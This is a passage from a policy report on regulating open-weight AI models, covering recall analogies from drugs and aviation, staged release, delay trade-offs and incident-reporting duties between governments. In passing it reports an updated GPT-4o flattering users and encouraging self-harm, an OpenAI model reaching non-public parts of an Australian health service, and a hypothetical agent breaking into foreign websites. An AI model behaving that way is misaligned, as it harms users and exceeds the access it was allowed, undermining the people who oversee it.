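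If China stays out, members can still regulate the cloud companies that sell access to Chinese open models in their countries. A regulator could require approval before a company offered a new one. This would be much easier to enforce than a ban on goods that embody AI, because cloud companies list the models they sell. It would also give outside developers a reason to apply voluntarily, since being listed in Amazon's catalogue brings customers and prestige. Hugging Face has signed the Paris Declaration and might agree to similar checks on the largest uploads. Neither measure would affect people who downloaded models from other sites and ran them privately.

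The agreement should also settle what happens to a refusal once an outsider publishes an equally capable model. Keeping the refusal in force would hurt the member's developer without protecting anyone, so the developer could have the right to a quick new review comparing the two models. But each careless release abroad could then weaken the standard for every member. To limit this, reviewers could require evidence that the outside model is as dangerous as the refused one after further training, not merely that their published scores are similar.

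Hedlin proposes competing with outsiders instead. He wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. Businesses might well prefer such models to Chinese ones, but attackers would choose whichever capable model had the weakest limits.

His other suggestion is that the United States could share its methods for removing dangerous abilities from open models with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Chinese companies could adopt these methods without a treaty, so sharing them might affect the outsiders' own releases. Tencent and Moonshot have already reduced their models' hacking abilities before release, so some developers outside a scheme would probably use a better method if it did little harm to their models' other abilities.

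## Correcting an approval that turns out to be wrong

Even a scheme that included every capable developer would sometimes approve a model it should have refused. Drug and aviation authorities make the same kind of mistake, but they can usually stop people from using the product within days. A regulator that wrongly approved open weights would have much weaker remedies, so it would need to catch most of its mistakes before the weights were published.

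### Recalling a drug

In July 2018 European regulators learned that some packs of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, contained a probable carcinogen. The contaminated ingredient came from one Chinese factory. The regulators announced recalls on 5 July, and the FDA announced recalls in the United States on 13 July. At the end of September, after inspections, the FDA stopped imports from the factory and European authorities barred companies from using its valsartan.

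A drug recall works because the manufacturer prints a batch number on every pack and records which wholesalers bought the batch, and the wholesalers know which pharmacies they supplied. European inspectorates run a rapid-alert network that reaches partners outside the EU, and a warning about a life-threatening defect is supposed to go out at once. If the fault lies in the drug itself, a regulator can suspend its licence, which stops all new sales.

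The valsartan had probably contained the impurity since the factory changed its process in 2012, so some patients had taken it for years. The recall couldn't undo that exposure, but patients soon needed new tablets, which came from other suppliers.

### Grounding an aircraft

Aviation authorities correct a design through airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or change an aircraft by a deadline. An owner who misses the deadline can't legally fly the aircraft. National registers show who owns each aircraft. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded the 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, and EASA adopted the order although no European airline flew that version. The FAA approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and the aircraft returned to service as each one passed inspection.

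An Airbus case is a closer parallel to AI because the fault was in software. After an A320 suddenly lost altitude in October 2025, Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of its flight-control computers. On 28 November it told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, and EASA made the instruction binding. Most of the aircraft only needed an earlier version of the software, and airlines had finished nearly all the work by 1 December. The 737 MAX groundings of March 2019 took about as long, even though there was no agreed fix.

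In all these cases the authorities could find out who held the product and which units were faulty. The holders also needed something from someone else to keep using it, such as another pack of tablets or permission to take off. People who download a model's weights can do so anonymously, can alter the file until nobody recognises it, and need nothing further from the developer to keep using it.

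### Models that developers withdrew

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

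In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and took them down within hours, explaining that it had missed a toxicity test that Microsoft requires before release. By then users had copies, which they put back on Hugging Face, and other companies later sold access to the model through their own APIs. Microsoft was correcting its own decision, not a government's, but a regulator might make the same kind of mistake.

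In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator whose main download page was there. Runway gave no detailed reason. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working until their users pointed them to a mirror, which volunteers soon provided.

Neither case shows what would happen if a government ordered every major host to search for copies. Hosts do remove files that are plainly malicious. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a page that imitated an OpenAI model and installed password-stealing software. Hugging Face disabled the page, but it had recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated that number, so it is a poor measure of how fast a real model spreads. Researchers then found six more pages with similar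 code, which suggests that a removal order naming a single page would miss others like it.

### What a regulator could still do

**Removal from hosts.** Takedown orders mainly deter casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds. To catch modified copies, a host could infer which base model a variant came from or look for a watermark the developer hid in the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that people can defeat both methods with some effort. A search for variants would also catch harmless ones that businesses trained for their own work.

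A notice could set a date by which cloud companies must stop offering the model, much as an airworthiness directive sets a deadline for aircraft owners. This would give a hospital using the model time to switch. Like other controls on cloud companies, the notice would not affect people who run the weights themselves.

**Warnings to defenders** can work even if nobody finds the copies of a model. If testers discovered that a published model was good at breaking into a type of hospital software, the regulator could tell the software's maker and the hospitals so they could fix the weakness. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and a public warning would also tell criminals which model to download. The regulator could brief software makers privately first and publish the warning once they had a fix.

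**Restrictions on the developer's next release** would not affect existing copies, but they still matter because most users switch to a better model when one appears, and the same developer may supply it. Attackers may keep the old model if the new one has stricter limits. A regulator could also make the developer revoke the old model's licence, but this would stop only people who respect licences. Özcan and colleagues note that users allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

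### Hosted access first, weights later

Because these remedies are weak, the best substitute for a recall is to delay publication and use the time to look for mistakes. The developer would first offer the model only on its own servers, then publish the weights after a set period if nothing alarming happened. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example of what a developer can learn this way. Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

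Monitoring a hosted service misses some of the risks of releasing a model's weights, because its users can't alter the model as freely as people who hold the weights. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) suggests letting selected customers train the model further on the company's servers, so that developers can study the results and fix problems before a full release. An intermediate stage could follow Özcan and colleagues, who would let only credentialed researchers download models that exceed a safety threshold. That would give a regulator a list of holders, as in aviation, though the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights shows how quickly such a list can become incomplete.

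OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, which Commey calls the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. It published the smallest version in February and the full one in November, and looked for misuse in between. In August, two researchers at Brown University published their own replica of the full model, so the staged release delayed public access to a model like it by about six months instead of the intended nine.

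Lee and Hedlin write in Delo that the Chinese company Zhipu and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are preparing a similar framework, which has three zones. Developers could publish green-zone models in full. They would release yellow-zone models in stages, with access for vetted researchers, and hold back red-zone models until a review was complete.

### What three months and nine months would buy

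Suppose a member's developer finishes a model as capable as the best closed ones, and developers outside the scheme publish comparable weights four to seven months later, which is the British estimate for hacking ability. For simplicity, assume the outside model is equally likely to arrive at any time in that window.

With a three-month wait, the developer still publishes one to four months ahead of its competitors, and attackers who need weights get them three months later than they otherwise would. With a nine-month wait, the outside model is always released first, after five and a half months on average, so the remaining three and a half months delay no one who can use the outside model.

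Most open-weight developers are behind the best closed models. If the member's developer is four months behind, comparable outside weights arrive zero to three months after it finishes its model. Either wait then delays attackers by only a month and a half on average.

| | Three-month wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay to attackers, developer level with the best closed models | 3 months | 5.5 months |
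| Average delay to attackers, developer four months behind | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Average part of the wait that delays nobody, developer level | None | 3.5 months |
| Average part of the wait that delays nobody, developer four months behind | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Chance of seeing a misuse that appears on the hosted service about once every six months | 39% | 78% |

The last row assumes that incidents occur at random and that the developer notices each one. That row is the best argument for waiting longer, since nine months would double the chance of finding a rare problem. But if a comparable outside model is available by then, holding back this one prevents much less harm.

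During a wait, companies that can't send their data to someone else's servers have to do without the model or use a foreign one. Commey points out that hosted access may expose their prompts to the provider. If non-members don't wait, some of these companies will build their products on an outside model and stay with it, and that model may have weaker limits. Hosting could also shorten the gap through distillation.

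These figures support a short wait. An objection period of 30 to 60 days could run while the model was hosted, so a three-month wait would add only one or two months. The regulator could extend the wait if a serious incident came to light during hosting. A standard nine-month wait would make sense only if the main outside developers were also waiting, in which case it would gain the full nine months.

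### A duty to tell partners

A partner that had accepted a wrong approval would need to hear about the mistake quickly, because hosts can hope to limit only the first copies. The agreement should therefore require the home regulator to report certain events within a fixed time, including a new test that finds a dangerous ability the first tests missed, a published file that differs from the tested one, and a serious incident traced to the model or a variant of it. Theft of the weights during the hosted stage should also count, because it ends the delay without anyone deciding to end it.

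The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI could be a model for deadlines. Under the code, developers should send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office, so a recognition agreement would have to add a deadline for passing them to partners, perhaps 24 hours. It should also set out what partners do next, such as notifying the hosts and cloud companies in their own countries. The report would need the model file's digital fingerprint and enough detail for a partner to repeat the test. Only cleared officials should receive those details, because they could help an attacker.

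The developer of an open-weight model often won't know that something has gone wrong. Security firms, cloud companies and victims are more likely to find out, so a duty to report problems would have to cover at least the security firms and cloud companies.

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 falls well short of this. Bessent described it on 10 November as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. A private understanding may be more detailed.

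Analysts expect the channel to deal with emergencies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, and Kyle Chan gives the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A warning through the channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it would come after the harm, and neither government would have to disclose that a model it had allowed to be released was more dangerous than it had thought.

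Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, according to Lee and Hedlin, although some states do. The White House accord that six companies signed in September sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to notify regulators. Trump's new task force is developing ways to report incidents but is not a regulator.

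The channel also leaves out anyone who is not a party to it. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is not a party, so it would have no right to an alert through the channel.

Regulators may not respond to an alert even when they have a channel for receiving it. In 1999, according to The Straits Times, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A recognition agreement could include a penalty for not responding, such as freezing the approvals of any regulator that fails to answer an alert within a day.
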